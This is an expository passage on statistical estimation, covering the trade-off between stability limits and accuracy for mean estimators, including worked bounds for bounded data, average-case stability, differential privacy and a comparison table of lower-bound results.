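When β is very large, the limit has no effect. When β = 0, only estimators that ignore the data qualify.

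For data between −r and r, the trade-off between stability and accuracy can be found exactly. If every point in a data set starts at −r and the points are changed to r one at a time, each change moves the estimate by at most β, so the first and last estimates differ by at most nβ. The true means differ by 2r, so one of these two estimates must be wrong by at least r − nβ/2. Multiplying the sample mean by nβ/(2r) attains this bound as long as β is at most 2r/(n + √n). When β reaches this limit, the error is r/(1 + √n), the lowest worst-case error any estimator can achieve, so a larger β cannot reduce it.

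For n = 100 and r = 1:

| Stability limit β | Lowest worst-case root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.75 |
| 0.010 | 0.50 |
| 0.015 | 0.25 |
| 0.018 or more | 0.09 |

Chakraborty and colleagues call a transition sharp if, apart from logarithmic factors, there is one critical level of stability. An estimator can be as accurate as if there were no stability limit when the limit is well above this level, but no estimator does substantially better than a constant guess when the limit is well below it. In the bounded example, the critical level is of order r/n, so a limit just above it does not reduce accuracy. When the transition is gradual, a wide range of limits allow estimates that are useful but less accurate than they would be without a limit.

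Average-case stability is a weaker requirement. It limits how much the estimate changes, on average, when one point rather than another is left out of a data set of n + 1 points. The average is over all pairs of left-out points, and the limit must hold for every possible data set. For bounded data, the two kinds of stability reduce accuracy by about the same amount. For heavy-tailed data, in which very large values occasionally occur, the average-case limit is substantially easier to meet at the same accuracy. Some methods can satisfy only the weaker requirement. For instance, an earlier result shows that algorithms restricted to sparse solutions cannot have worst-case stability. Bagging, which averages estimates from many resampled data sets, achieves average-case stability quite generally.

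Requiring stability for every data set rules out some estimators that are very stable in practice. For example, if half the readings are −1 and half are 1, the median is 1 when a −1 is left out and −1 when a 1 is left out, so the average change over all pairs of omitted readings is 1. With n Gaussian readings, replacing one typically moves the median by at most about 2.5/n. Empirical sensitivity reflects this typical stability because it averages over random data.

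The stricter requirement is useful when the data might be anything, as in differential privacy. A standard method for differential privacy adds noise to an estimate before publishing it, in proportion to the most that one person's data could change it, so a smaller β means less noise.

The results differ in what they assume and what they bound:

| Result | Change to the data | Assumption | Lower bound on |
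|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | Symmetric contamination of a fraction η | None beyond regularity | Worst-case variance |
| Hampel | One added point | Limited influence | Variance on clean data |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | One replaced point | Limited change for every data set | Worst-case error on clean data |
| García Trillos and colleagues | Small noise in every point | No bias | Change in the estimate |
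| Iverson and colleagues | A fraction η of points replaced | Error of order d/n | Change in the estimate |

The Wasserstein-Cramér-Rao bound can also give a lower bound on error. Suppose θ is the centre of the distribution and lies between −r and r, and the noise sensitivity never exceeds S, which is below 1/n. The average estimate then changes by at most √(nS) per unit change in θ. Over the whole range, θ changes by 2r but the average estimate changes by at most 2r√(nS), so the bias at one end is at least r(1 − √(nS)) in absolute value. With n = 100, the sample mean has a noise sensitivity of 0.01. An estimator limited to a quarter of that sensitivity must have a bias of at least r/2 in absolute value somewhere in the range.
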